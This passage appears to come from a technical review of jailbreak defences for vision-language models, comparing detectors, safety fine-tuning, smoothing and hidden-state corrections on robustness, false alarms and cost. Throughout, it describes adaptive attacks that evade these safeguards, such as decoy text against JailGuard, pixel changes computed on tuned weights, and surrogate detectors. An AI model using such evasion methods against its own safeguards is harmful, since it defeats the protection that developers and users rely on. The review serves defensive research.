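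Tramèr is suspicious of strong detectors because nobody knew how to gain much robustness from extra computation at the time of answering. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct tasks with many valid answers where extra computation does make the defence much more robust. The defender publishes a trained model, the attacker studies it and chooses the inputs, and the defender can then compute further before answering. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, this defence succeeds on tasks where no fixed model trained with the same resources can.

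This is the closest thing to a theoretical argument for reactive defence. However, Gluch and colleagues built their tasks from encryption schemes, and their proof gives no reason to think that comparing eight answers or redrawing a picture is the right way to use the extra computation. Still, if the proof's assumptions hold, nobody can prove in general that a reactive defence is no better than a well-trained model.

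### JailGuard and CIDER

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard against an adaptive attacker, but only on text. Two of its text mutators make more changes to sentences that contain frequently repeated words, because jailbreak templates tend to be repetitive. The attacker, knowing this, added harmless text full of frequent words to draw the changes away from the attack. On 200 attack prompts, detection fell from 90% to 84% with one of these mutators, targeted replacement, and from 84% to 82.5% with the other, targeted insertion. With two mutators that choose positions at random, it fell by 2 percentage points or less.

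These losses are small, but the attack targeted how JailGuard chooses which words to alter. JailGuard detects disagreement between the answers to altered copies of an input, so a more direct attack would look for an input whose altered copies all produce consistent answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers cannot know where the random alterations will fall. The inventors of random resizing relied on a similar argument, but their defence still failed.

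The image version of JailGuard has not been tested against attacks designed to evade it. Since a single broken copy can reveal an attack, an attack that survives each copy independently with probability s evades detection across all eight copies with probability s⁸, which is 43% for s = 0.9 and 92% for s = 0.99. Such stability is possible under random resizing, where some images have fooled a classifier ten times out of ten. Rotation by up to 180 degrees is a much harsher alteration, so an attacker might need larger and more visible pixel changes to survive it, but JailGuard's evaluation does not measure how much larger.

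Xu and colleagues report no adaptive test of CIDER. An attacker who knew about it would need an image that stays about as close to the harmful request after denoising as before. PixelDefend is a discouraging precedent, because it also used a generative model to remove adversarial changes and lost most of its accuracy under adaptive attack. But CIDER uses the denoiser to detect attacks, and evading detection at several stages of denoising may be harder than getting one cleaned image misclassified.

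### MirrorCheck against an informed attacker

Fares and colleagues went much further with MirrorCheck, assuming an attacker who knows the protected model, the image generators, all the encoders and the detection rule. The attacker wants the model to give a false description, and the picture generated from that description to look enough like the original to pass the check. To make this harder, the defence chooses its encoders at random and adds fresh noise to their weights for every image.

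In the main test, accuracy at the highest noise level rose from 71% with one encoder to 99% with ten. With seven or more encoders, it was above 98% at every noise level. Results were worse in a second test, which used a different attack objective. The table gives detection accuracy in the second test without and with the added noise.

| Encoders used | Attacker knows all | Attacker knows all but one | Attacker knows all but two |
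|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 50% | 90% / 90% | – |
| 2 | 60% / 70% | 70% / 80% | 90% / 90% |
| 3 | 65% / 75% | 65% / 75% | 80% / 80% |
| 4 | 65% / 75% | 65% / 80% | 85% / 85% |
| 5 | 75% / 85% | 75% / 90% | 85% / 80% |

If half the images were clean, as in the other experiments, MirrorCheck did about as well as chance when it used a single encoder that the attacker knew. Using more encoders clearly helped. The exact numbers mean little, because every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 images per result, and the main test used only ten image-target pairs.

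The high scores in the main test are also suspicious. On the same VLM, UniDiffuser, Fares and colleagues used ten encoders and detected an ordinary attack transferred from another model with about 92% accuracy. The adaptive attacker was easier to detect, despite knowing far more. Athalye and colleagues list a similar pattern, in which attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with full access, as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The adaptive search also ran for a fixed number of rounds, whereas Athalye and colleagues ran theirs until it converged.

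Fares and colleagues followed the advice of Athalye and colleagues and averaged over the random noise when they computed the attack. This is good practice, but it doesn't prove that the defence holds. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences based on random noise often owe their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, and that a defence can have this problem even if it passes all five of the usual checks.

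Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 98% accuracy means that the false-alarm and miss rates add up to 4%. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, so results this good would imply that a captioning system, though a very slow one, could describe about 96% of images acceptably, apart from its ordinary mistakes, after changes of 4/255. In Fu and Zhang's comparison, changes a quarter of that size reduced every adversarially trained version of CLIP to 61% accuracy or less on each of nine data sets. Captioning and classification are different tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a stronger attack would find more weaknesses in MirrorCheck.

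To evade MirrorCheck, an attacker has to meet two conflicting requirements: the description must be false, yet a picture generated from it must match the original. The adaptive images were also noticeably worse at producing the intended false descriptions. MirrorCheck therefore seems to make integrity attacks harder, though by an unknown amount.

### Fine-tuned models by the same standard

Safety fine-tuning builds the defence into the model's weights, so the natural adaptive test is to use the fine-tuned weights to compute the changes to the image's pixels. Several researchers have done this or have exploited what the model learned in training. The table shows their results alongside those for the detectors.

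| Defence | What the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard (Zong and colleagues) | The tuned weights | Toxic outputs rose from 15% to 38% |
| VLGuard (Yin and colleagues) | The tuned weights | ImgJP succeeded 88% of the time on LLaVA-7B |
| VLGuard, mixed (Chen and colleagues) | Opening words that the model had learned to trust | Success rose from 0.2% to 55% |
| SafeMLLM (Yin and colleagues) | The trained weights | ImgJP succeeded 3% of the time, VAA 0% |
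| ProEAT (Lu and colleagues) | No small computed pixel changes in the main comparison | Unknown |
| JailGuard, text (Zhang and colleagues) | The rule for choosing which words to alter | Detection fell from 90% to 84% |
| JailGuard, images | No adaptive test | Unknown |
| CIDER (Xu and colleagues) | No adaptive test | Unknown |
| MirrorCheck (Fares and colleagues) | Everything, including all the encoders | 50% to 85% accuracy in the harder test |

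Ordinary safety fine-tuning fails when the attacker knows about it. VLGuard's near-perfect results against fixed attacks disappear when the attacker uses the weights or the training data. Neither CIDER nor the image version of JailGuard has faced a comparable test, so there is no basis for calling either one safer.

SafeMLLM has the best result in the table, which is consistent with adversarial training's record on image classifiers. The evidence is still thin, because Yin and colleagues computed two existing attacks on the trained weights but did not design a new one around SafeMLLM's training method. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious objective for an attack often makes a defence look much stronger than it is, so a low success rate from standard attacks is only preliminary evidence that a defence holds.

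The same doubt applies to the comparison by Fu and Zhang, in which methods that clean the image or its features outperformed adversarially trained versions of CLIP. COLA, the best of these methods, came first on all nine data sets under attack. On food photographs its accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 18.6% for the best adversarially trained model. Fu and Zhang used one standard attack and do not say whether they adapted it to each defence. If they computed it on CLIP without the cleaning step, they tested COLA only against an attacker who did not know about it. The input transformations of 2018 kept over 60% accuracy under those conditions, but fell to zero once attackers took them into account.

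### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

A failed attack only shows that one attacker failed. Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common result over many noisy copies of an image, can do better because it comes with a proof. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard formula for the size of change it can withstand in 2019:

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common result, and p_B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33.

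An attacker who changes the image by a length r shifts the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the leader's position on the bell curve from Φ⁻¹(p_A) to Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The formula gives the length R at which the two positions meet, so the leader stays ahead under any smaller change.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is

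R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58

A change of length 0.25 could then reduce the leader's probability from 99% to about 91% at worst, which leaves the result the same.

This is a very small radius for a whole image. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by 16/255, the length is

(16/255) × √150,528 ≈ 24.3

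or about 42 times the radius. Even a change of 1/255 to every value has a length of 1.5, which is well outside the guarantee. Extending the radius to 24.3 at the same probabilities would take noise with a standard deviation of about 10.5, more than ten times the whole range from black to white. Nothing of the picture would be left. An attack outside the radius won't necessarily succeed, but the proof no longer excludes it.

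The defender also has to estimate p_A from a sample. To be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99, the defender needs nearly 700 noisy copies that all give the same result. With ten matching copies, the number SmoothGuard uses, the defender could conclude only that p_A is slightly above one half, and the guaranteed radius would be almost zero.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* applied such proofs to VLMs. Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so a useful guarantee has to cover a category of answer, such as harmful or harmless. The guarantee holds for whichever category was most common, so if a model already complies with a harmful request shown with an ordinary photograph, smoothing can certify that it will keep complying.

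SmoothVLM's bound offers no protection against a patch that still works after some of its pixels have changed, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for one. *Seeing No Evil* found that some pixel attacks on Qwen-VL still work under mild noise, even though they were not designed to withstand it.

### Attackers who lack the weights

Supporters of detectors can reply that these tests assume an unrealistically powerful attacker. Someone who wants to misuse a commercial chatbot usually cannot see the weights of the chatbot or its detector, and the company can limit queries or close accounts that send suspicious images. The MirrorCheck results partly support this argument. With one encoder, detection accuracy was 55% if the attacker knew which encoder it was and 90% if not. But with five encoders and no added noise, keeping one of them secret made no difference.

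Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, but they think a convincing test should at least let the attacker query the model and know its architecture and training method. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, because a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and Wagner found that keeping a detector's parameters secret was not enough, because an attacker who knew how it was trained could train a similar detector, make images that fooled it, and use them against the original. This may be even easier with VLM defences, since MirrorCheck relies on public encoders and image generators, and Zhang and colleagues have published JailGuard's code.

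Keeping the weights secret protects much better against computed pixel changes than against other attacks. An attacker can enlarge the lettering in a picture or disguise a request in another way without using gradients. Chen and colleagues needed only a public data set to find the opening words that defeated VLGuard, and the attacker in *Blind, Not Weak* succeeded more often by trying several forms of each request. Limiting failed attempts is likely to help more against such attackers than keeping the weights secret.

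## What does each defence cost?

A defence can mean fewer correct answers, longer waits and higher costs for users. Developers spend most of the time and money for safety fine-tuning once, before release. JailGuard and CIDER add time and expense to every request, and most requests are harmless.

### Losses on ordinary questions

Weng and colleagues attacked the six models in MMJ-Bench and also tested them on MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images. The questions cover recognition, reading, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and maths. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the table gives the averages.

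| Model | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield-A | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.26 | – | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 0.20 | – | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Qwen-VL had the highest score without a defence. JailGuard halved that score and CIDER cut it by about 40%, while VLGuard raised it slightly. The two detectors, JailGuard and CIDER, refuse the inputs they flag and pass the rest to the model unchanged, so nearly all of their losses must come from false alarms. A refused question presumably scores close to zero, so if a detector flags easy and hard questions equally often, the fraction of the score lost is roughly its false-alarm rate.

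By this estimate, JailGuard flagged about 2% of the questions on LLaVA-1.6 and about 80% on the smaller MiniGPT-4. The 80% is surprising because Zhang and colleagues developed JailGuard's image settings on MiniGPT-4. Weng and colleagues altered the images only by rotating them. In the original test, rotation alone flagged about 18% of harmless inputs, though those inputs came from the models' own training data. MM-Vet also includes pictures with writing and questions about where things are, and rotating such a picture can change the correct answer.

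Weng and colleagues conclude that VLGuard and AdaShield-A have a "minimal to positive impact" on ordinary performance. For AdaShield-A, this holds only on average. Its protective prompt halved LLaVA-1.5's score, but gains on four other models kept the average almost unchanged. Jing and colleagues also ran AdaShield-A on LLaVA-1.5, with MM-Vet questions as the harmless inputs, and about 97% of the inputs it stopped were attacks. The prompt may therefore have made the model's answers worse without making it refuse harmless questions, although the two teams may have used different prompts, since AdaShield-A generates its own.

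VLGuard has the best results in the table, but MM-Vet questions rarely sound dangerous, so they seldom trigger the over-refusal that other tests found after fine-tuning. Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard on rewritten MM-Vet questions, and a VLGuard-tuned LLaVA-1.5 treated 40% of these as attacks. The detectors in the same comparison flagged between 20% and 35%.

### What JailGuard's false alarms mean in practice

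In the original image test, JailGuard caught 353 of 400 attacks but flagged about 124 of 600 harmless inputs, a false-alarm rate of nearly 21%. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 74%.

The 74% precision applies only to a test in which 40% of the inputs were attacks. If π is the share of attacks among all requests, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

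πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. JailGuard would catch about 880 of the attacks but would also flag about 206,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only one flag in 235 would be correct. If one request in ten were an attack, about a third of the flags would be correct. The same detector could therefore be tolerable on a service that attracts many attackers and useless on a general chatbot.

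If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one harmless request in 1,100, for half the flags to be correct. JailGuard's false-alarm rate is more than 200 times that.

A later test had similar results. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) ran JailGuard with its original threshold and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer the altered copies. JailGuard flagged 13% of harmless image inputs, including 20% of those from MM-Vet, and caught about half of the attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about one flag in 250 would be correct. Asking GPT-4.1-Mini whether an input was an attack worked much better. It caught about 74% of the visual attacks and flagged only one of 460 harmless inputs, so about one flag in four would be correct at the same attack rate. It also takes one extra query instead of JailGuard's eight.

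Low false-alarm rates are hard to establish with small tests. SALLIE, a detector introduced by Azov and colleagues, compares a model's internal activations with stored examples of attacks and harmless inputs. One version caught 97.5% of visual attacks and flagged none of the 460 harmless inputs. But with so few harmless inputs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.8%, in which case only one flag in nine would be correct. Ruling out a rate above 0.09% with the same confidence would take more than 4,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

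A threshold can also fail when the harmless inputs change. Azov and colleagues set another version's threshold to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on their validation data. On the test data, that version flagged 11% of harmless image inputs, and 37% of those from one collection.

### Why CIDER refuses so many ordinary questions

Xu and colleagues report that CIDER lowers models' MM-Vet scores by about 30%, even though its threshold rejects only 5% of clean images. MMJ-Bench has the same CIDER scores for the four models that appear in both papers, so it is not an independent check on this result. The loss on those four models is larger, at about 42%, when measured against MMJ-Bench's scores without a defence.

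Xu and colleagues suspect that CIDER is too strict, because it refuses outright once it has flagged an image. This explains why a false alarm leaves the user without an answer, but not why there are so many false alarms. A likely reason, which they did not test, is that they set the threshold using photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests, whereas ordinary questions are usually about the picture.

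Suppose the threshold is a drop of 0.02 in similarity. An unrelated photograph and a harmful request might have a similarity of 0.18, which denoising lowers to 0.175, so the image passes. A photograph of a terrier and a question about the dog's breed might start at 0.30. If denoising blurs the coat and ears, the similarity could drop to 0.27, and CIDER would refuse a harmless question. These values are invented, but they illustrate how a threshold that passes 95% of mismatched pairs could stop many matched ones.

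Two of Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. CIDER mostly reduced scores for recognition, knowledge and writing, and hardly affected reading, spatial awareness or maths. A question about what something is tends to be close in meaning to the picture, whereas a question asking for the answer to a sum may have little in common with an image of the sum. When they replaced the diffusion denoiser with a traditional smoothing filter, which preserves less detail, the average score fell further, from 18.5 to 17.2 out of 100. The protected model never sees the smoothed image, so the filter can only have lowered the score by causing more refusals. Neither result is decisive, and the drop with the smoothing filter is small.

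A direct test would be to set the threshold again using harmless questions paired with the images they are about. The new threshold would probably have to be higher, which would let more attacks through. On some models, changing the threshold might not help at all. In the test by Liang and colleagues, harmless inputs on LLaVA tended to lose more similarity than attacks did, so any threshold would probably flag harmless inputs more often than attacks.

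### Running time and training

Xu and colleagues timed both detectors on single requests with answers of up to 300 tokens.

| Model | No defence | With CIDER | With JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.4 s | 7.4 s | 53.2 s |
| GPT-4V | 7.6 s | 8.6 s | 61.0 s |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.0 s | 38.0 s | 313.8 s |

JailGuard took eight to nine times as long as the undefended model, as expected, since it needs eight extra answers. CIDER added 1.02 seconds on every model because the time it takes to denoise and compare does not depend on the answer's length. That delay is 16% of LLaVA's normal time but only 3% of MiniGPT-4's.

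JailGuard's delay can be much shorter if the service processes all eight copies at once. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a check would then take one or two seconds and use about 25% more memory on MiniGPT-4. The model would still have to write eight extra answers.

Fine-tuning adds nothing to the time per request. Weng and colleagues trained each model on VLGuard in under two hours on two A40 GPUs, which is at most four GPU-hours. On LLaVA-1.5, JailGuard adds 47 seconds per request and would use that much processor time after about 300 requests. CIDER adds one second and would reach it after about 14,000. These figures assume similar processors and one request at a time, but the gap is so large that the assumptions hardly matter for a busy service. At a million requests a day, the undefended model would keep 74 processors fully occupied. CIDER would add about 12 and JailGuard more than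 500.

A larger model takes more compute to fine-tune, but also more to query, so JailGuard still uses a lot of compute by comparison. CIDER uses the same amount per request whatever the model's size. If a model took 100 times as much compute to train as LLaVA, CIDER could check about 1.4 million requests before using as much compute as the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning requires a lot of labour as well as GPU time. Someone has to collect the safety data, check that the model still answers harmless questions and repeat the work for each new model. A company that runs ten small models with little traffic might reasonably prefer one detector for all of them, if its false alarms were acceptable.

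### When the model is closed

A company that builds a product on someone else's closed model may be unable to fine-tune it. It also can't use SALLIE, which needs access to the model's activations. Azov and colleagues suggest running an open model in front of the closed one and reading the open model's activations instead, but they did not test this.

A company without access to the model's weights can still use JailGuard or CIDER. JailGuard sends its eight copies to the closed model, and the company pays for each. Zhang and colleagues put a check at 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, or about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices, which would be around $10,000 for a million requests. CIDER is much cheaper to run because it uses the company's own hardware and sends nothing extra to the provider, though the harm from its refusals of ordinary questions may outweigh the savings on computing.

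The provider, by contrast, can fine-tune the model, read its activations and run a detector. Its customers benefit from the fine-tuning without doing anything, but they have to accept any over-refusal it causes.

### Newer detectors

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 avoid repeated queries and need far less computation to run than JailGuard. *JailDAM* (2025) compares each input with a stored memory of unsafe concepts. It took 15 minutes to train, while AdaShield-A needed about two hours to prepare its prompts, and it detected attacks about 60 times faster than the next-fastest method in its comparison. However, JailDAM wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless questions that Jing and colleagues had rewritten.

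*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) adds a harmfulness detector to the model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) introduces SafeProbing, which looks for signs of danger while the model writes its answer. The table compares their added time with that of SALLIE and HiddenDetect, an earlier method that also reads activations.

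| Method | Tested on | Time added or taken per check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness detector from *Posterior Reweighting* | Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL | 0.13–0.27 s added (9–18%) |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6, image inputs | 0.42 s |
| SALLIE | Three small models, image inputs | 0.5–2.0 s, not counting the image encoder |
| SafeProbing | Text requests | 0.64–2.58 s added (12–48%) |
| JailGuard, run by Azov and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | about 12.9 s |

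The researchers used different hardware and inputs, so only the large differences are meaningful. The detector in *Posterior Reweighting* added 0.13 seconds with the smallest Qwen3-VL model and twice that, 0.27 seconds, with the largest, although the paper describes its overhead as nearly constant across models. The time to write an answer almost quadrupled between the same two models, so the detector's relative overhead fell from 18% to 9%.

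SALLIE spends most of its time searching its stored examples. For one model, a more compact version of the examples cut search time from about one second to less than 0.05 seconds, with nearly the same validation results. SALLIE also needs about 65,000 labelled examples and up to 10.7 GB of storage per model, so, like fine-tuning, it requires some work before deployment.

*Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (2025) tested VLMs as the judge for self-driving vehicles. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered in as little as one to three seconds per camera frame, but their accuracy on jailbreaks was between zero and about 20%. Larger models were more accurate but slower.

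### Ways to reduce the cost

JailGuard can use fewer than eight copies. Zhang and colleagues recommend four to six when resources are short, and found that accuracy did not drop much. Four copies would halve the extra queries and cause fewer false alarms. If the copies behave independently, the share of inputs that pass four copies is the square root of the share that pass eight. False alarms would then fall from 21% to 11%, and detection from 88% to 66%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, one flag in 167 would be correct instead of one in 235, so using four copies would do little to solve the problem of false alarms.

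A higher threshold is another option. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs using overall results on data in which 40% of the inputs were attacks. A service that sees few attacks should give false alarms much more weight and accept that it will miss more attacks. Xu and colleagues propose several thresholds for CIDER, stricter for some types of content than for others, but leave this for future work. A service could then keep the strict threshold for requests about weapons, for example, and relax it for questions about dogs, but it would first need some way of recognising the type of content.

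Running a defence only on inputs that look risky saves the most computation. Suppose a quick screen passes 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests on to JailGuard, and the two make their mistakes independently. JailGuard's average computation per input would fall by about 90% and its false-alarm rate would drop to about 2%, while it would still catch 84% of attacks. One flag in 26 would be correct. VALD, the defence against false descriptions, already screens inputs this way.

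In practice, the mistakes may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues found that the false alarms hardest to avoid came mainly from creative requests, whose answers vary anyway. A screen that looks for danger would keep most of those requests from reaching JailGuard, but it would still send JailGuard harmless questions that sound dangerous. JailGuard would probably flag any of these that the model refuses in at least one copy. The remaining false alarms might therefore mostly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

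## Does combining the two kinds of defence help?

After fine-tuning on VLGuard, LLaVA refused plainly written harmful requests, but pixel changes computed on its tuned weights still made it comply. CIDER, by contrast, checks images for tampering and relies on the model to refuse harmful requests. People who favour layered defences cite differences like this one to argue that neither kind is enough by itself, but that each may stop attacks that get past the other.

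### Independent and shared failures

Suppose two defences each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 20%, and the second defence adds nothing. In general, the share of attacks that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 12%. A negative correlation, which means that the defences tend to miss different attacks, leaves less than 4%.

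The MMJ-Bench results for VisualAdv with small changes give a rough estimate of ρ for two layers, the model's own refusals and JailGuard. It is about 0.5 on LLaVA-1.5 and about −0.6 on InstructBLIP, so JailGuard complemented InstructBLIP's refusals well but LLaVA-1.5's poorly.

Two defences can miss the same attacks even if they work in unrelated ways, because some attacks are harder for any method to stop. Suppose both defences stop all of the easier half of attacks, and each independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each defence then misses 20% of all attacks. Together they miss 8%, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. An attacker who uses only the harder half gets past both defences 16% of the time.

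Extra layers can also add false alarms. If two layers each flag 5% of harmless inputs, and a service refuses anything that either one flags, it will refuse 5% of harmless inputs when the layers make the same mistakes and 9.75% when their mistakes are independent. Layers that check for different things are better at catching attacks, but they usually refuse more harmless inputs too.

### Training for noise and then cleaning

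Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, paired a proactive measure with a reactive one. They first found that adding even mild random (Gaussian) noise to images makes VLMs less safe. They gave the models 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and counted an attack as successful if a classifier scored the continuation as toxic. Noise raised the success rate from 35% to 44% on MiniGPT-4, from 51% to 57% on InternVL2 and from 58% to 60% on LLaVA-1.5. This raises a concern about defences such as SmoothGuard that add noise on purpose.

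The proactive part is fine-tuning on Robust-VLGuard, a data set of 1,000 examples from VLGuard, 1,000 text safety instructions and 4,467 ordinary questions with detailed answers. Half the text instructions come with an unrelated photograph, because an attacker's image may have nothing to do with the request. During training, Wang and colleagues added noise of varying strength to the images 70% of the time. They trained only the image encoder, which took about three hours on one GPU.

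The reactive part, DiffPure, adds a little noise to each incoming image and then removes noise with a diffusion model. CIDER uses a similar denoiser to detect tampering, whereas here the model receives the cleaned image. With only a few denoising steps, the cleaned image still differs slightly from the untouched original. Wang and colleagues checked whether these differences resemble Gaussian noise, partly by measuring their kurtosis:

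Kurt[X] = E[((X − μ)/σ)⁴]

Here μ is the mean of the differences and σ is their standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for Gaussian noise and higher when extreme values are common. The attacker's pixel changes were clearly not Gaussian, but what remained after about 50 to 150 steps was nearly Gaussian.

The models' behaviour supports this account. Attacks of three strengths succeeded 54%, 59% and 67% of the time on the original MiniGPT-4. After cleaning, all three rates were about 45%, almost the same as with random noise. Cleaning had turned several attacks into one weak disturbance, which was still harmful but which a developer can prepare for in training.

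The table shows MiniGPT-4's results with the attack of medium strength.

| Model | Clean image | Random noise | Attacked image | Attacked image after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 44.1% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| Trained with noise | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Alone, cleaning reduced the attack's success rate by about a quarter and training by a tenth. If each had made the same proportional reduction when combined, 41% of attacks would have succeeded, but only 13.6% did. Training made the model much safer with clean or noisy images, but the attack cancelled most of that gain unless cleaning weakened the attack first.

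The other two models improved less. On LLaVA-1.5, the combination lowered the attack success rate from 62.5% to 43.9%, but the trained model produced toxic text 43.6% of the time even with clean images, and cleaning an image can remove only what the attack adds. Pairing ordinary safety fine-tuning with input mutation had a similar result. JailGuard lowered the success rate on a VLGuard-tuned LLaVA from 70.4% to 52.1%, close to that model's 50.3% on clean images.

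These tests concern toxic language and optimisation-based attacks. Such light cleaning would probably leave a request written in the image legible. In the MiniGPT-4 comparison, the attacker also computed the images without accounting for the diffusion step. Attackers who did account for cleaning largely defeated PixelDefend.

### Reading the model's internal state

A detector can also look for signs of danger inside the protected model. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They argue that a VLM often begins to move towards a refusal internally even when it ends up complying.

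HiddenDetect first needs a list of words that are typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". It represents the list as a vector r with one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, set to 1 for the listed words and 0 for the rest. The detector then converts the hidden state of each layer l into scores over the same vocabulary, hₗ, and compares the two:

Fₗ = (hₗ · r) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖r‖)

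A high Fₗ means the layer tends towards refusal. Jiang and colleagues use a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers where this measure best separates the two. For a new input, HiddenDetect sums Fₗ over those layers and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

The choice of layers matters a great deal. On FigStep's images of written requests, AUROC was 0.83 with the selected layers of LLaVA-1.6, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50 (no better than guessing) without the selected ones. The refusal signal peaked later when a request came with a generated picture, and attacks succeeded more often when the signal peaked late.

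HiddenDetect's average AUROC across two text and two image collections was 0.92 on LLaVA-1.6, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL. JailGuard and CIDER scored between 0.68 and 0.76 on the same tests. The image attacks were all generation-based, and the harmless image inputs all came from MM-Vet, so some of the separation between attacks and harmless inputs may reflect differences between data sets.

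HiddenDetect is reactive, but it depends on what earlier safety training taught the model. It can catch a request that the model recognises as harmful but still answers. If training never taught the model to associate a request with refusal, both the model and the detector are likely to fail, so the two layers are not fully independent.

### Correcting the internal state

Other researchers use the model's internal state to restore refusals instead of flagging inputs. Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA-1.5-7B openly harmful text with ordinary photographs. The model answered unsafely 61.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% when given the text alone. A blank image raised the rate almost as much, to 56.9%.

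They suggest that any image moves the hidden state away from the region in which the language model learned to refuse. Their method, CMRM, estimates this movement by comparing the text alone with the same text and a meaningless image. It then subtracts the movement:

h* = h₀ + α(h_t − h_c)

h₀ is the hidden state for the real input, h_t the state for the text alone, and h_c the state for the text with the meaningless image. The strength α is normally about 1, since much larger values make the model malfunction. When CMRM estimated the movement separately for each input, the share of unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, and accuracy on science questions fell by about two percentage points. Fine-tuning on VLGuard did slightly better, with 0.2% to 2.0% of answers unsafe.

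The result held up poorly in a later comparison, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026). On LLaVA-1.5, CMRM reduced attack success only from 85% to 75% on requests from Hades and from 81% to 49% on MM-SafetyBench, and it cut the MM-Vet score from 32.1 to 15.3. The images in these tests showed harmful scenes and words. Because CMRM's correction is based on a blank image, it may undo the effect of having an image at all without undoing the effect of harmful content in the image. CMRM worked much better on another model, ShareGPT4V, though it also lowered that model's MM-Vet score.

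Wei and colleagues propose a narrower correction. They noticed that harmful answers often contain safety warnings, and that hidden states for harmless inputs, refusals and successful jailbreaks form three separate groups. They conclude that the model usually detects the harm but answers anyway. Guo and colleagues had found that images make safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart, but they averaged over all text and image tokens. Wei and colleagues look only at the last token, where the image's many tokens cannot outweigh the request.

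Their method, JRS-Rem, starts from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals. The jailbreak direction d is the average state of the jailbreaks minus that of the refusals, scaled to length 1. For a new input, the system measures how far the image has moved the state in that direction:

s = (h_with image − h_text only) · d

If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole movement, JRS-Rem subtracts s·d from the state and leaves the rest alone.

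In a two-dimensional example, let d = (1, 0), and suppose an image moves the state by (3, 4), a distance of 5. The movement along d is 3, or 0.6 of the total, so JRS-Rem removes it and keeps (0, 4), which carries other information about the image. If a harmless image moves the state by (0.5, 5), the movement along d is about 0.1 of the total, so JRS-Rem leaves it unchanged.

On LLaVA-1.5, JRS-Rem lowered attack success on the Hades requests from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%, so the direction evidently matters. JRS-Rem reduced the MM-Vet score by only half a point. It also cut the success rate of images with computed pixel changes from 76% to 11%. It was less effective when the text was innocent and only the picture showed the harm, lowering the success rate of those Hades attacks on LLaVA-1.5 from 67% to 35%.

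The tests also include three versions of MML, an attack that disguises requests in images, and about 9% of these attacks succeeded with JRS-Rem applied. But Wei and colleagues kept the original harmful request in the text and altered only the picture. The model did not have to decode anything, so the results are weak evidence of how well JRS-Rem works against attacks that encode the request in the image.

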